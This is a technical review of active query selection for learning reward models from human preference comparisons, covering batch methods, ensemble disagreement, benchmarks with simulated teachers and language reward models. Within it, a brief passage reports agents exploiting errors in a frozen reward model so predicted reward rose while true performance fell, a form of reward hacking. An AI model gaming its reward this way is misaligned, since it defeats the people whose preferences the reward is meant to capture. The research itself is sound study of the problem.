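The DPP was significantly better than every other method (p < 0.005) on all tasks except Lunar Lander, where successive elimination did best. Simulated annealing was the only method that tried to optimize the joint target, but it was given no more time than the slowest of the others. It probably came third more because its search was short than because of the target.

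The DPP took about 3 seconds per query, no longer than the heuristics. Synthesising queries one at a time took between 36 seconds per query on Driver and 146 on Swimmer, and again gave poor results on Lunar Lander and Tosser. Over the first four minutes of learning, the DPP was clearly more accurate than both one-at-a-time and random selection. This mostly reflects speed, because a learner can generate about 80 queries in four minutes at 3 seconds each but only six or seven at 36 seconds. Bıyık and colleagues expect that one-at-a-time selection from the same pool would learn more per answer than the DPP, but they considered it too slow to run, so their experiments don't show how many extra answers batching requires.

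With Driver, they also varied the batch size and found, as expected, that larger batches save computing time but require more answers. They suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size later, because the first answers are the most informative.

### Scoring the batch as a whole

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, compute the joint information directly instead of relying on distance. For answers y₁ to y_b, the score of a batch is

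I(y₁, …, y_b; w) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σᵢ E[H(yᵢ | w)].

The second term is a sum because the answers are independent once w is fixed. The first is the joint entropy, which counts information shared by several answers only once. The learner starts with the best single query and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Because the returns diminish, this greedy search finds a batch with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. In the earlier example, a second copy of the query would add 0.17 bits instead of 0.71. A copy with A and B swapped would also count as a duplicate, because the score depends on the answers and not on ψ.

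Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on image classification, where the learner chooses which images a person should label. In one experiment they tripled a set of handwritten digits and added slight noise to the copies. Choosing the ten images with the highest individual information gain did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the ordinary set of digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for the top-ten method. With batches of ten, it was also nearly as accurate on this set as choosing one image at a time.

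The joint entropy is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible combination of answers. Ten images with ten classes each have ten billion combinations, so Kirsch and colleagues switch to random sampling after about four images. Preference queries are easier because they usually have only two answers. A batch of ten has 1,024 combinations, and choosing its last query from 200 candidates with 1,000 sampled weights takes roughly 200 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Greedy joint selection would therefore have been practical in the robot experiments, at least after preselection. None of the three robot papers tested it, so it remains unclear whether a DPP does better or worse than the joint objective it replaces.

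### Batches for language models

Developers who train language models on human preferences need batches because many people label comparisons in parallel and retraining a large model after each answer would be too expensive. A query here consists of a prompt and two responses.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), Melo, Tigas and colleagues judged that joint scores like BatchBALD's require too much computation at this scale. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a diversity term to the information gain of each query. The term estimates the entropy of the selected prompts, using the language model's internal representation of each one. It favours prompts far from their neighbours and prompts in regions from which the learner has selected little so far. After each choice within a batch, the learner updates this term but not the information gain, which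 reduces the computation needed.

BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on a dataset of Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on one of news summaries. Its diversity term depends only on prompts, so it would count two very different pairs of responses to the same prompt as redundant. The term also needs a weight β to balance it against the information gain. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) objects to such settings in general, because a learner that collects its data only once cannot tune them. A designer can tune them on simulated rewards instead, as was done for the DPP in 2019, but then has to assume that the simulated rewards resemble real ones.

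*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selected queries in batches of 50, because waiting for each label is often impractical. Over 50 runs on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, its own method predicted preferences better than D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling. D-optimal design, a classical way of choosing measurements to make the estimated parameters as precise as possible, did well early but then improved little, because this version did not use the labels it had collected. Uncertainty sampling did use them, and it started slowly but eventually caught up. Updating between batches therefore seems to matter most in the later stages.

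Another option is to keep choosing queries one at a time and make the update faster. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains a neural reward model on a few labelled queries and records how its parameters change. It then restricts learning to the few directions that capture most of this change. After each answer, it updates a normal distribution over these directions using an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as new measurements arrive. The learner can then use every earlier answer to choose the next query, but people still have to answer one at a time.

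## Ensemble disagreement in deep reinforcement learning

Volume removal and information gain both average over samples from the learner's posterior. In deep reinforcement learning, the reward model is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, which makes sampling its posterior impractical. A common substitute is to train several reward models on the same answers and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to train simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons, without hand-picked features.

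Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predicted answer across the separately trained models. In their APReL library, Bıyık and colleagues use "disagreement" for a different rule, by Katz and colleagues, that looks for two likely reward vectors that are far apart.

### Why an ensemble stands in for the posterior

Bayes' rule applies to a neural network just as it does to a linear reward, but the posterior is harder to sample from. Even the small network that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. The posterior density is also no longer log-concave. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the reward function. Every peak therefore has a vast number of identical copies, and a Metropolis walk that starts near one may never reach the others.

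*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) describes several ways to approximate the posterior. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to it, but one well-known version doubles the number of parameters and is sensitive to its settings. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random part of the network for each prediction and treats the varying outputs as samples.

An ensemble is a simpler method, in which the designer trains several networks from different random starting weights, on differently sampled data, and treats each one as a draw from the posterior. The networks should agree where the person's answers determine the reward, but may disagree where the data doesn't constrain them.

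Clarke points out that an ensemble is not a true Bayesian approximation, though it has given good uncertainty estimates in practice. Posterior samples fall in each region in proportion to its probability, whereas the result of training a network depends on its starting point and the optimiser. An ensemble is also a very small sample. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, while Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 weight vectors for only a handful of features.

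### How the learner picks its segments

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns from the predicted reward, the learner sends pairs of segments to a person, and the reward models train on the answers collected so far. To choose the pairs, the learner goes through three steps:

1. It samples ten times as many pairs of segments as it will show, all from the agent's own trajectories.
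2. Each reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each segment and turns the difference between the two totals into a probability, using the logistic choice model.
3. The learner computes the variance of these probabilities across the models and shows the person the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose that three models give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for one pair, and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for another. The variances are 0.096 and 0.002, so the learner chooses the first pair. Uncertainty sampling would choose the second, because the average prediction for that pair is exactly 0.5.

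Christiano and colleagues write that each model predicts "which segment will be preferred". This could also mean a vote for A or B. With three votes, the variance can only be 0 (unanimous) or 0.22 (two against one), so it would not distinguish between pairs with the same split. Clarke and other later researchers computed the variance from probabilities.

Christiano and colleagues trained each model on its own bootstrap sample so that the models would differ. If the person has answered n queries, each sample is n draws from those answers with replacement. On average it contains about 63% of the distinct answers, some more than once. The ensemble also provides the agent's reward, which is the average of the three models' individually normalised outputs.

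| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Length of a segment | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Answers from people | 700 | 5,500 |
| Answers from an untrained agent's behaviour | 25% of the total | 500 |

With a simulated teacher, the robots learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers. The paper gives the same three numbers for Atari, probably by mistake, since it later discusses Atari results with 3,300 simulated answers. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query. They could also declare a tie or say that they couldn't compare the segments, and the learner discarded the pairs they couldn't compare.

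The learner scores only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. An Atari run of 50 million steps contains two million non-overlapping segments, which make about two trillion pairs. With a budget of 5,500 answers, the learner scores about 55,000 pairs.

Three models also give a very noisy estimate of the variance. If their predictions behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the estimated variance would be as large as the variance itself. Even if every candidate pair had the same true variance, the highest tenth of the estimates would be at least 2.3 times the average. Some of the selected pairs therefore score highly only by chance.

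### What the variance measures

Ensemble variance is half of the part of the volume removal score that comes from disagreement between the candidates. Write pᵢ for the probability that model i gives to answer A, and p for the average over the n models. Rearranging the earlier split of that score, 2p(1 − p), gives

Var(pᵢ) = p(1 − p) − (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The subtracted term is the average noise that would remain in the person's answer if one of the models were correct. Information gain has the same structure, with the entropy h in place of the quadratic:

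h(p) − (1/n) Σ h(pᵢ).

Like information gain, the variance therefore discounts the person's noise and scores a pair of identical segments at zero. Clarke makes the same point about the standard deviation, which ranks pairs in the same order as the variance.

Variance and information gain can still rank pairs differently. Suppose that the ensemble has two equally likely models:

| Predictions | p(1 − p) | Average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
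|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.206 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.119 |

The variance is slightly higher for the second pair, but the information gain is much higher for the first, because an unexpected answer would reveal more. In the first pair, answer B has a probability of 0.01 under the first model and 0.40 under the second. If the person gives answer B, which happens about one time in five, the probability of the first model falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The more likely answer A raises it to 0.62. In the second pair, either answer moves the probabilities only to 0.7 and 0.3.

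When the predictions pᵢ are close together, the information gain is approximately 0.72 × Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p)) bits, where p is their average. For the same variance, the gain is therefore larger for pairs with p near 0 or 1.

This preference is only as reliable as the confident prediction it depends on. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.94, and the two information gains become 0.136 and 0.096 bits, so the gap between them is less than half what it was. The assumption also multiplies every variance by 0.81, which leaves the variance ranking unchanged.

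### The comparison with random queries

To test the selection rule, Christiano and colleagues ran their method with queries chosen uniformly at random. They still averaged all three reward models, so only the choice of queries differed. They also ran a version with random queries and a single reward model. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of averaging several models. A simulated teacher gave 700 answers per run for the robots and 5,500 for Atari.

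The results were mixed, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance". They show learning curves for the individual tasks but give no table of scores or estimate of how many answers the rule saved. They call the rule a crude approximation and would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information, but they left that to future work.

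Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the comparison as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks, which would be about 11 if the comparison covered all 15. A rule with no effect would do better in 11 or more of 15 tasks about 6% of the time, so the count is weak evidence of an average benefit. The individual curves are even less certain, because each averages only five runs for the robots and mostly three for Atari. Clarke needed 40 runs to get a stable average on CartPole, a much simpler task in which a cart balances a pole.

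Active selection could also save little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Asking for a third fewer answers would therefore save about $12. The savings would be larger with experts, whose time costs more.

### Returning to uniform sampling

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), three of whom had also worked on the 2017 paper, dropped both the ensemble and active selection in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained one reward model and chose segments uniformly at random from the agent's trajectories. They write that they would ideally select by uncertainty, but that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed the reward model's updates.

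They give no figures for this comparison, so it's unclear how many games or runs it covered. Their setting also differed from the earlier one. The agent first imitated human demonstrations and used a different learning algorithm, and the nine games included three in which exploration is difficult.

The published scores don't show whether selected queries work better than random ones either. Without demonstrations and with 6,800 answers to random queries, the 2018 agent scored about 3,000 on Beamrider and 1,600 on Enduro. The 2017 agent, with 5,500 answers to selected queries, scored 10,000 on Beamrider and 0 on Enduro. These differences are large and in opposite directions, so they probably come from the learning algorithms.

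Uniform sampling from the agent's own trajectories has the advantage of showing the person each kind of behaviour about as often as the agent produces it. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit errors in the model in three of the games, so its predicted reward rose while its true score fell. With continued feedback, people could correct this behaviour as soon as it became common. A learner that selects by variance would also find the errors if its models' predictions differed, but not if all the models made the same mistake.

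### Testing seven explanations

Clarke tried to find out why active selection had given such mixed results. The seven possible causes were:

- continuing to train an old reward model instead of starting afresh
- selecting too many queries at once
- the choice of selection objective
- the method of estimating uncertainty
- poor uncertainty estimates in general
- tasks that are too easy
- tasks in which informative segments are too rare

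In the first experiments on CartPole, no objective, including information gain, improved on random queries. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each round helped both random and active selection. Choosing one query at a time instead of ten reduced the number of answers that information gain needed. This fits the problem described in the previous section, that the highest-scoring queries in a batch repeat one another. The 2017 rule also takes the highest scores without checking for duplicates.

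With both changes in place, Clarke compared four ways of scoring a query: information gain, standard deviation, entropy and the variation ratio, which is the probability of the less likely answer. None was significantly better than random selection, and replacing the ensemble with dropout made no difference. Christiano and colleagues had suspected that their crude rule was at fault, but on this task a better rule did not solve the problem.

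Clarke then added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs. Random selection needed many more answers because about half of its queries were duplicates. Information gain was hardly affected, so the uncertainty estimates were at least good enough to avoid repeats. The more likely explanation was that CartPole was too easy. About 30 answers were enough to train a good reward model, and an ensemble trained on so few may estimate its uncertainty poorly.

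Clarke also tested the methods in a small gridworld, a 4 × 4 board on which the agent has to reach a goal square. In the simplest version, 17% of the segments from a randomly moving agent contained the goal. Active selection did not beat random selection, but Clarke ran this comparison only once. In a harder version with a lava square to avoid, about 95% of the segments had no reward, 4% had a negative reward and 1% had a positive one. Averaged over three runs, information gain and standard deviation both needed fewer answers than random selection in this version.

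The lava task also shows why it matters to discount noise. About 90% of the time, two random segments both have zero reward, and the simulated teacher reports a tie. A good reward model predicts 0.5 for these pairs, so they get the maximum score under variation ratios, which for two options is the same score as volume removal. The standard deviation scores these pairs near zero if the models agree on 0.5. Clarke was surprised to find that variation ratios did significantly worse than standard deviation, but the variance identity would predict this.

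Clarke concluded that active selection helps when a task needs more than a few answers and the agent produces informative segments often enough for some to enter the pool. If such segments are too rare, a sample of ten times as many pairs may not include any. In the driving game Enduro, for example, a randomly exploring agent rarely passes another car, so there may be no good behaviour to compare.

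*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found a similar dependence on the number of answers. Its learner chose queries from a fixed set of recorded behaviour for a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah. Ensemble disagreement beat random selection after 25, 50 or 100 initial random queries, but its advantage was greatest after 50. The paper suggests that 25 answers were too few to train an ensemble that could estimate its own disagreement, and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without further selection. These results cover only one task, but they suggest that the useful range of initial answers can be narrow. Later benchmarks compare the selection rules on more tasks.

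### When the models agree and are wrong

Ensemble variance measures uncertainty about the person's preferences only if the reward models generalise in different ways. Suppose all three models give answer A a probability of 0.9, but the person would usually choose B. The variance is zero, so the learner has no reason to show the person this pair. Volume removal and information gain would make the same mistake if they relied on these models, whereas random selection would sometimes select such pairs.

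Bootstrap sampling does little to prevent this. About 63% of the answers in one model's sample also appear in any other model's sample. Resampling cannot supply answers about behaviour the person has never seen, and networks with the same design may extrapolate from the existing answers in the same way. They will also all learn any consistent error in those answers.

The problem is probably worse when the models share their starting weights. Developers of language models usually build a reward model from a pre-trained network because this requires far fewer human answers. Gleave and Irving copied one pre-trained model with 417 million parameters for each ensemble member, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained it on human comparisons of summaries. They randomly weighted each comparison 0 or 2 for each member, so each member trained on a different half of the data.

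The learner sampled 16 comparisons at a time from a large dataset and requested an answer to the one with the highest variance, until it had 4,096 answers. Over five training runs, this did not significantly beat random selection. Neither did uncertainty sampling or a rule that picked a random ensemble member and asked about whatever that member rated highest.

The cause could have been a poor selection rule or poor variance estimates. To separate the two, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human answers and used it as a simulated teacher. They knew this teacher's answer probabilities exactly, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the variance was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so even then the variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were still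 well calibrated: answers given a 70% probability turned out to be right about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore estimate accurately how uncertain an answer is without showing how much of that uncertainty comes from a lack of training data.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pre-trained model left the ensemble members too similar. They say that staying close to that model reduces the number of human answers needed, but also reduces the diversity that the variance depends on. They did not test an ensemble of separately pre-trained models, so this explanation is a conjecture. Summarisation may also be a task where random selection is hard to beat. The networks of Christiano and colleagues were not copies of a pre-trained model, so a shared pre-trained model can't explain why their rule failed on some tasks.

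### When the disagreement does not matter

Even when high variance reflects real uncertainty, it can lead to a useless question. Reward models tend to disagree most about behaviour unlike anything in their training data, such as a robot lying on its back with its legs tangled. If the agent no longer ends up in that position, the person's answer makes the reward model more accurate without changing what the agent does.

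Suppose the variance is 0.15 for pairs that show the agent with tangled legs and 0.05 for pairs that show two ways of walking. The learner shows the human a pair with tangled legs, even if the agent now spends nearly all its time walking. Information gain has the same weakness, because it measures what an answer reveals about the whole reward function, including the parts the agent never uses.

Christiano and colleagues limited the problem by taking candidate pairs from the agent's own trajectories, so the learner could not generate bizarre segments. But those trajectories include clumsy early behaviour and random exploration. Keeping only the 10% of pairs with the highest variance can make unusual segments more common in the queries than in the agent's behaviour. Later methods reduce this by favouring segments that the current policy is likely to produce.

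A similar concern applies to language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a procedure that selects prompts on which several automated judges disagree about the responses, then trains a model on those prompts. It warns that the selected prompts or responses may be longer, or the responses more likely to be cut off at the length limit, so any benefit could come from training on long or difficult text. The paper proposes comparing the selected prompts with a random selection and with prompts that have similar initial scores but were not chosen for disagreement. Its pilot includes only the random comparison, so the results can't rule out these explanations.

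## Tests of query selection with simulated teachers

Clarke's experiments suggested that active selection helps only on tasks that need more than a few answers. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) compared selection rules on harder tasks, with simulated walking robots and robot arms. Their learning method, *PEBBLE*, changes the 2017 approach of Christiano and colleagues in two ways. The agent first explores without human input, earning reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that even the first queries show varied behaviour. It also reuses old experience, recomputing the rewards whenever the reward model changes. The selection rule is a separate component, so researchers can swap it and keep everything else the same.

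In each feedback session, the learner chooses pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience. Four rules matter here:

- Uniform sampling picks pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling is the variance rule of the previous section.
- Entropy sampling is uncertainty sampling with a single model, and keeps the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5.
- Coverage sampling ignores the reward models. It joins the states of both segments into one long vector and chooses pairs so that every candidate lies close to one of the chosen pairs.

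Lee and colleagues compared the first three rules, using ten runs for each and a simulated teacher that made no errors. With 1,400 answers, disagreement and entropy sampling both did better than uniform sampling on Quadruped, a four-legged robot learning to walk, but not on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. Similarly, with the robot arm, the rules hardly differed for closing a drawer or opening a window, but disagreement and entropy sampling generally did better on the harder tasks, such as opening a drawer.

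The harder tasks also took far more answers than most people would give. The drawer-opening task had a budget of 25,000 or 50,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 25,000 answers would take 21 to 35 hours. Lee and colleagues gave 50 to 200 answers when they taught robots new behaviours themselves, such as a backflip, but they did not compare selection rules in those trials.

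### Six simulated teachers

An error-free teacher is unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with six teachers. One is error-free, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks according to the logistic choice model, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
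| Skip | Refuses to answer if both segments have very low rewards |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the later steps of each segment |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves, because both are a tenth of the average reward the current agent earns over the length of a segment. If the agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 30 in an average segment of 50 steps, and the threshold is 3. Skip then does not compare two segments that both earn less than 3, and Equal declares a tie if they differ by less than 3. Myopic gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight.

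The Stoc teacher is wrong more often when the two segments have closer rewards. It picks the worse segment 38% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.5, and less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. The Mistake teacher is wrong equally often on every pair.

B-Pref scores a method by dividing the true reward its agent earns by the true reward earned by an agent trained directly on that reward. Wrong answers often lowered scores severely. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Training the reward model on softened labels, which treat each answer as slightly uncertain, barely helped.

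### The ranking on Quadruped

Lee and colleagues compared the selection rules at budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 answers. Besides the four rules above, they tested two hybrids, which shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy and then use coverage to pick a spread-out set from the shortlist. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

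Coverage sampling in B-Pref measures the distance between raw states, so two pairs can be far apart because of joint positions that have no effect on the reward. This may explain why coverage did not help more, even though the learner asked 100 or 200 queries per session and earlier work had found that diversity improves batches. That earlier work measured the distance between a few features that a designer had chosen because they mattered for the reward. B-Pref did not test whether this difference was the cause.

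This comparison used only Quadruped, one of B-Pref's four tasks. PEBBLE had already shown an advantage for disagreement and entropy sampling on Quadruped, but none on Walker, which is also in B-Pref. The benchmark therefore confirms that the advantage persists with other teachers and when coverage sampling is added to the comparison, but it provides little evidence of how common the advantage is across tasks. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary with the task.

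Entropy sampling did well even though it does not distinguish noise in the answers from what the learner has yet to learn, a weakness it shares with volume removal. The design of the teachers may explain this. Oracle's answers contain no noise, so a prediction near 0.5 means either that the model has more to learn or that the two segments are nearly equal. Mistake adds the same amount of noise to every pair, so the noise does not make one pair a better choice than another. Of the six teachers, only Stoc gives answers that are much noisier on some pairs than on others, so the benchmark does little to test the main theoretical advantage of disagreement sampling.

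In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) followed B-Pref's experiments and selected queries by disagreement among three reward models, citing B-Pref as evidence that ensembles improve the final behaviour. Their new reward model also learns to predict what happens after each action. With 50 answers from an error-free teacher, PEBBLE's agent reached 21% of the benchmark return on Walker without the new reward model and 66% with it, using disagreement to select queries in both cases. PEBBLE's researchers had found no gain on the same task from changing the selection rule, though they used many more answers.

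### Choosing pairs from recorded behaviour

In PEBBLE, better answers change how the agent behaves, which changes the pairs available for later queries. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* removes this loop by drawing the pairs from a fixed set of recordings. The agent then trains on the same recordings with the learned reward and collects no new experience.

The researchers first checked whether the reward mattered for each dataset by training the agent with every reward replaced by zero or by the dataset's average reward. The table gives the agent's score on four of the 17 datasets.

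| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, random destinations | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| HalfCheetah, moderately good behaviour | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert behaviour | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 123 | 130 | 29 |

The agent needed to know the actual reward only in the maze. This is because the training algorithm imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher rewards than expected. If all rewards are zero, all the weights are equal and the agent copies the recordings, which is good enough if the recordings are good. A constant positive reward can also give the agent information about the task. If episodes end early when a robot falls, for example, the robot collects the reward for longer by staying upright. This may be why the average reward worked so much better than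 zero on the Hopper recordings.

No selection rule can make much difference on a dataset where a constant reward works as well as the true one. The researchers therefore focused on five datasets where uninformative rewards caused a substantial loss, with the threshold set at 20%. They calculated the loss as the gap between the score with the true reward and the best score with an uninformative reward, divided by the gap between the score with the true reward and the worst score with an uninformative reward. The loss was about 87% for the small maze and 2.5% for the moderately good HalfCheetah recordings.

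### Two selection objectives and two estimates of uncertainty

On these datasets, the researchers tested two selection objectives, disagreement and information gain, each with two ways of estimating uncertainty, an ensemble and dropout. Their disagreement score counts the models' votes for A or B instead of comparing their probabilities. With the usual seven models, the score can take only four values, so many pairs tie.

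A simulated teacher that made no errors answered the queries. In the small maze, the learner started with five random pairs and chose five more, one at a time. For HalfCheetah, it started with 50 and chose ten more in each of 15 rounds. In the table, scores are scaled so that an agent trained on the true reward gets 100 and one acting at random gets 0. Each entry is the mean of three runs, and the last row averages the five datasets.

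| Dataset | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah, random behaviour | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |
| Average | 87 | 98 | 102 | 72 | 69 |

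Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four of the five datasets. Random queries were clearly ahead on the fifth, merging traffic, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that ensemble disagreement won on all five. Ensemble information gain beat random queries on three datasets. Dropout disagreement beat them only in the small maze, and dropout information gain did not beat them on any dataset.

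On average, replacing the ensemble with dropout lowered the score by about 26 points for disagreement and 33 for information gain. Switching between the two objectives changed the score by 5 points or less. A learner with poor uncertainty estimates can therefore do worse than one that chooses at random, with either objective.

But when the researchers trained the agent with a different algorithm, dropout did better than the ensemble. They suggest that selection rules and training algorithms may interact in complex ways.

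With only three runs, the scores are very uncertain. The researchers also report an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs. By that measure, ensemble disagreement's lead over random queries in the medium maze shrinks from 15 points to less than 1. For the kitchen robot, disagreement overtakes information gain, 139 to 103.

If both averages describe the same three runs, we can roughly reconstruct the results in the medium maze from them. The median run scored about 110 with random queries and about 96 with disagreement, but the worst run with random queries did no better than an agent acting at random. On this evidence, selection may have helped mainly by protecting the learner from an unlucky draw of 15 pairs.

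The datasets that the researchers set aside also indicate how noisy the scores are. On moderately good HalfCheetah recordings, where the reward hardly matters, random queries and ensemble disagreement scored about the same, as expected, at 102 and 103. On expert HalfCheetah recordings, where the reward should matter just as little, random queries scored 104 and ensemble disagreement 176. Such a large gap probably has little to do with the quality of the learned reward, so the smaller gaps in the mazes may not either.

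### Language reward models

In their early test, Gleave and Irving found that ensemble variance did no better than random selection. The answers came from people who had already compared the summaries for another project, so they contain real human noise. This noise varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the model's uncertainty. That could explain why uncertainty sampling failed, but not why variance did, because variance is meant to discount such noise. Gleave and Irving also point out that their learner could choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and that generating new pairs might make selection more useful. BAL-PM, the batch method described earlier, later beat random selection on Reddit summaries.

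*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement to decide which prompts need a label from an outside judge. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are split, AERO sends a pair of responses to the judge. If the reward models largely agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. A penalty during training keeps each reward model close to its own random starting point, which helps to preserve the diversity that Gleave and Irving suspected their ensemble lacked. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, AERO won 15.3% of comparisons in a standard test that corrects for length, after 31,500 labels. SEA, the closest earlier method, won 14.2% after 45,300. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the two methods tied at 44.4%, with 18,300 labels for AERO and 27,300 for SEA, but this was a single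 run. To check that the benefit came from disagreement, Singhal and colleagues also tried sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random. Over three runs on a small Llama model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every number of labels compared. The judge was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same pair, so the result does not show how well AERO works with noisy human labels.

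### Errors on pairs that are hard to judge

None of these simulated teachers makes errors that depend on how hard a pair is for a person to judge. Most of them compare total rewards perfectly, and Mistake errs at a fixed rate. Stoc comes closest, since it errs more often when the rewards are similar. But a person compares two short videos without seeing their total rewards. A small difference in speed may be hard to see even if it adds up to a large difference in reward. A person may also struggle to compare clips that differ in several ways at once, even if the true reward clearly favours one.

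This could change which selection rule looks best. Suppose an active learner always finds pairs on which half of its candidate rewards predict one answer with certainty and half predict the other, while only one random pair in three splits them this way and the rest reveal nothing. If the person is wrong 10% of the time on every pair, active selection yields three times as much information per answer as random selection. Now suppose the selected pairs are hard, so the person is wrong on 30% of them but on only 5% of the random pairs. The table gives the average information per answer, in bits, for a learner that knows these error rates.

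| | Errors on 10% of all pairs | Errors depend on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Random pairs | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With random selection, the learner now learns twice as much per answer. These numbers are invented, but B-Pref offers some evidence that selected pairs are closer than random ones. With the Equal teacher, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other rules. They still led to higher returns, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the information in uncertain queries. But the Equal teacher recognises every tie correctly, whereas a person may not notice that two segments are equally good, or may guess if the interface requires a choice.

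People can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Gleave and Irving cite a project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and got a model that mostly copied the first sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues thought the people comparing the summaries were short of time and preferred copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. Asking more questions averages out the random errors of a teacher like Mistake, but it would only reinforce a shared habit like this one. Myopic is the only B-Pref teacher with a consistent bias, which concerns the timing of rewards.

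A small pilot in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* compared the rules using human answers. Six people each answered 100 random queries about the medium maze, and the learner then chose which of those answers to use. Ensemble disagreement again did best, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward. But 100 random pairs probably include few of the extreme cases that a learner could find by searching a large dataset. The same limitation applies to Gleave and Irving's experiment, which also used human answers but had the learner pick the best of only 16 comparisons at a time. Neither test therefore shows how well people answer the pairs that a selection rule would rank highest in a large dataset.

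## Adding policy relevance and distinguishability to disagreement

Ensemble disagreement doesn't measure whether the agent still behaves as it does in the segments, or whether a person can tell which segment is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats both as criteria separate from uncertainty. Several groups have since built them into selection rules for deep reinforcement learning.

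### Asking only about recent behaviour

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why disagreement often does little better than random selection in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. PEBBLE and its successors draw candidate pairs from the agent's stored experience, much of which comes from earlier policies. A human's answer about such a pair may have no effect on what the agent does, as with the robot whose legs were tangled. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

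One experiment illustrates policy relevance with an agent that has to cross a square in a straight line. A simulated teacher answered eight queries about five-step segments. Disagreement and uniform sampling mostly picked segments from places where the current policy no longer went. A third method picked only recent segments, and its agent learned faster.

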